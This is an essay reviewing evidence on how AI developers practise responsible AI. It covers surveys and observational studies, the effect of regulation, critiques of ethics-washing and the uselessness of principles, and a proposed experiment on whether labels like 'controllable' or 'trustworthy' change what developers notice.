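According to these studies, practice has changed a good deal. Until about 2022, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some who found a bias did so "by happenstance". Since 2023, more have described regular tests, dedicated staff and documentation that counts towards their performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different samples, although it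 still relies on what they say.

Practitioners also describe serious obstacles:

- In more than 120 of the 161 papers, companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work.
- In more than 120, even people assigned to the work often lacked the necessary expertise or training.
- In more than 100, the available guidance or tools were too abstract to apply to real projects.

Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe and found that guidelines from large technology companies, too, didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding time and money for this work.

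Some developers did the work badly. Some tried to make a model fair by removing people's sex from the data, which might not help. A hiring program, for example, could still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Such a team could truthfully report that it had tested for bias, but a customer would learn almost nothing from that.

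Most of this evidence is self-reported. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, while 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. People whose job is responsible AI have an obvious reason to say it is improving. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they aren't outsiders either, although they report many findings that are unflattering to companies.

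The review also has hardly any evidence about developers who work under China's "controllable" or Japan's "human-centric" documents, because only nine of its papers included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict or classify, and teams building AI agents in 2026 may work quite differently. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

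### What researchers saw when they watched

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed one technology organisation in 2023, spending about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions, and also interviewed staff. The organisation had a governance team that wrote templates, trained data scientists and coached them individually.

Most of the data scientists largely ignored the programme. Responsible AI came up once in project meetings, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team completed its templates afterwards, just to show clients it had complied. An auditor who saw only the finished documents might have thought the team had used the templates throughout.

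When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage has led developers to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and to dismiss it when a project involves neither. If so, the label did change what developers do, but by giving them a reason to skip work. In one of the researchers' fictional examples, maintenance software detects that few people use a building's accessible lift and postpones its repairs, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. A team that thinks responsible AI is about race and gender could easily miss this risk.

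The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. Still, they saw behaviour that a survey about company policy would probably have missed, because a manager there could have truthfully answered that the company had templates, training and a governance team.

Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each of them looked for possible harms in their own project, using a tool based on Microsoft's impact assessment. They did one task without help. For a second task, they received two short stories, written by a language model, about harm from a system like theirs. Some people got plain stories, while others got stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising:

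| Group | Average time without stories | Average time with stories | New categories of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

Six people left the harms section blank in the first task. The five of them who then received vivid stories all found harms in the second task. One had said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it", but later accepted that a coding tool could work worse for code that wasn't in English.

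Everyone worked without stories first, so practice could explain some of the change between tasks. It can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both did the tasks in that order. Spending more minutes doesn't guarantee better work, and people probably try harder with a researcher listening than before a deadline. When the researchers contacted 25 people two months later, nine replied. All six who replied from the vivid group described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, but nobody checked these accounts.

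Everyone in this experiment used essentially the same "responsible AI" form, yet the average time on the second task doubled when the stories were vivid. A company could therefore benefit more from adding good examples to its form than from renaming it. There was also a hint in the ACM experiment that examples matter. One of its situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would have built the cheating software, while the other students were more willing to. But students weren't assigned to know the story, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

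### Does legal pressure help?

Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often attributed this to EU rules, particularly the General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy, the subject with the most established law, also came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. This fits the view that legal requirements affect developers more than labels do, although Europe also differs in other ways, such as its traditions of worker representation.

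Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and pay for the work. Staff also used the risk of future penalties to persuade their managers. The EU's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet, but these findings suggest they may already be changing what some developers do.

But legal pressure doesn't guarantee good work. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise, and the tests remained improvised.

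Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and fills in forms to satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They cite Edelman's research on human resources departments, whose procedures for complying with anti-discrimination law could operate without producing real reform. Courts may accept such procedures as evidence that a company took care.

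Under the AI Act, too, the hiring firm might produce an excellent risk file and still release exactly the program it had planned. Deng and colleagues would have regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The hiring firm could show, for example, that it found a gap between men and women in a test, postponed the release, and found a smaller gap in a second test.

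Customers can apply pressure too. In some companies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support only when customers showed they wanted explanations. A hospital that refuses to buy a hiring program without seeing its error rates might change the developer's priorities sooner than a national authority could.

### Are the labels a cover?

Some critics think companies promote ethical labels to avoid regulation. Metzinger, a philosopher, was a member of the EU expert group that wrote the guidelines for trustworthy AI. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, he defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and demanded binding, enforceable rules. By his count, companies had 23 of the group's 52 members, academia 19 and civil society 10, which made companies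 the largest bloc but not a majority.

The main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the job of defining them first went to Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a developer of algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. By the time of the slides, no non-negotiable red lines remained.

In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with the remarks about "ethical white-washing". Haggstrom had helped Metzinger draft passages that didn't make it into the final text. Both critics were close to the process, but they had also lost an argument over the wording, which is a reason for some caution about their account of companies' motives.

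Metzinger also objected to the label "trustworthy AI", calling it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*). He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

The guidelines did not prevent regulation in Europe, even if companies hoped they would. The AI Act followed in 2024. The charge that the guidelines delayed regulation is harder to test. The Act's first duties for high-risk systems will apply more than eight years after the guidelines, but negotiations and late technical standards explain at least part of that gap, and nobody knows how fast lawmakers would have moved without the guidelines.

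An opposing argument is that vague principles helped bring about binding rules. Most of the expert group's seven requirements have counterparts among the AI Act's duties, and officials and companies had time to discuss the vocabulary and try out the checklist beforehand. The guidelines very likely had some influence on the law, but this doesn't show that the law depended on them. The Act also bans certain practices outright, although the expert group had dropped its non-negotiable red lines. The guidelines therefore seem to have helped lawmakers more in choosing subjects than in setting limits.

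In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) observes that large technology companies use the terms "responsible AI" and "ethical AI" prominently in their marketing. Sifakis adds that published requirements often come without technical methods for meeting them or for checking whether a system meets them. Some studies in the industry review also describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations.

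A company can advertise its principles and follow them too, so marketing alone doesn't prove that a label is a pretence. Evidence of what the company gave up, such as a product it cancelled or a sale it refused, would be more informative. Microsoft's transparency report doesn't give the number of projects that reviewers stopped.

### Are the principles useless?

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) criticises ethical principles more broadly, calling them "meaningless" because people dispute them or can't apply them, "isolated" because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences.

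Defenders of guidelines accept that some of these criticisms apply to some guidelines. They reply that guidelines are immature rather than useless, that the problems Munn raises have possible solutions, and that some newer guidelines already address them. On this view, a vague demand for fairness is a reason to write and test a better guideline rather than abandon guidelines altogether.

The evidence in 2022 supported Munn on meaning. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) analysed 100 documents and websites containing AI principles, and 121 attempts to put principles into practice. These attempts included 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws or regulations, 10 training courses and eight standards. Most of the software dealt with fairness and bias. Responsibility, controllability and trustworthiness, the principles behind three of the four labels,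 had no software that developers could use to check them.

The defenders' reply has become stronger since then, because developers can now use the ISO/IEC specification on controllability to plan tests of a stop function, and the European draft on logging gives them specific records to keep. But Tidjon and Khomh studied documents, so they couldn't tell whether developers used even the tools that existed then.

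Munn's charge of isolation is also weaker than it was, because many more practitioners now know about responsible AI. But many still lack training, so they may recognise the word "fairness" without being able to choose a suitable measure of it.

The criticism that principles lack enforcement has held up best. Doctors can lose their licence for breaking their profession's rules, but most AI developers don't need a licence. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had already tried much of what defenders of principles recommend, including step-by-step templates and personal coaching. One developer would use a template only if ordered to, a problem that a clearer template would not solve.

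Enforcement alone doesn't ensure good testing either, as the improvised tests in banks and hospitals show. A hiring firm can define "fairness" as a precise test and require it, but the test will still be poor if the person running it has one afternoon and doesn't understand the result.

### How to compare the four labels

None of these studies compares developers who work under different labels. The ACM experiment compared an ethics code with a general appeal to ethics, and Nahar and colleagues compared two kinds of story. Deng and colleagues mention that product teams credited Google's guidebook for human-centred AI with revealing risks they had overlooked, and that some organisations have turned "trustworthy AI" frameworks into compulsory checklists and internal audits. But nobody gave similar teams the same guidance under another name, so the label may not have contributed to either result.

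An experiment could isolate the adjective. Developers would spend an hour reviewing the same hiring program under the same short policy. Only the name of the policy would vary: responsible, trustworthy, controllable, human-centred or simply "AI policy". The researchers would plant four faults, each close to the everyday meaning of one label:

| Label | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy | the stated accuracy is higher than the test results |
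| Responsible | nobody has approved the impact assessment |
| Controllable | the pause button fails while the program is reading a CV |
| Human-centred | recruiters can easily mistake a match score for a probability |

Graders who didn't know which label each developer had seen would count the faults found. If the word "controllable" directs attention to control, more developers in that group should find the broken pause button. Suppose 50% find it under the plain title and 70% under "controllable". With 93 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so five groups would need 465 people. Nahar and colleagues paid participants $35 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, payments would total roughly $16,000.

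The researchers could also tell a random half of each group that a reviewer would check their work, then compare the effect of the label with the effect of expecting a check. If the label made little difference but expecting a check made a large one, a company would know to spend its money on reviewers.

A label might also affect who does the work, which an hour-long experiment would miss. A company may assign the work to designers if it adopts the label "human-centred AI", to engineers if it adopts "controllable AI", and to compliance lawyers if it adopts "trustworthy AI". To study this, a large company could randomly vary the label on its assessment form across 100 product teams for a year. Researchers would compare who did the work, which tests they ran and how many releases they delayed.
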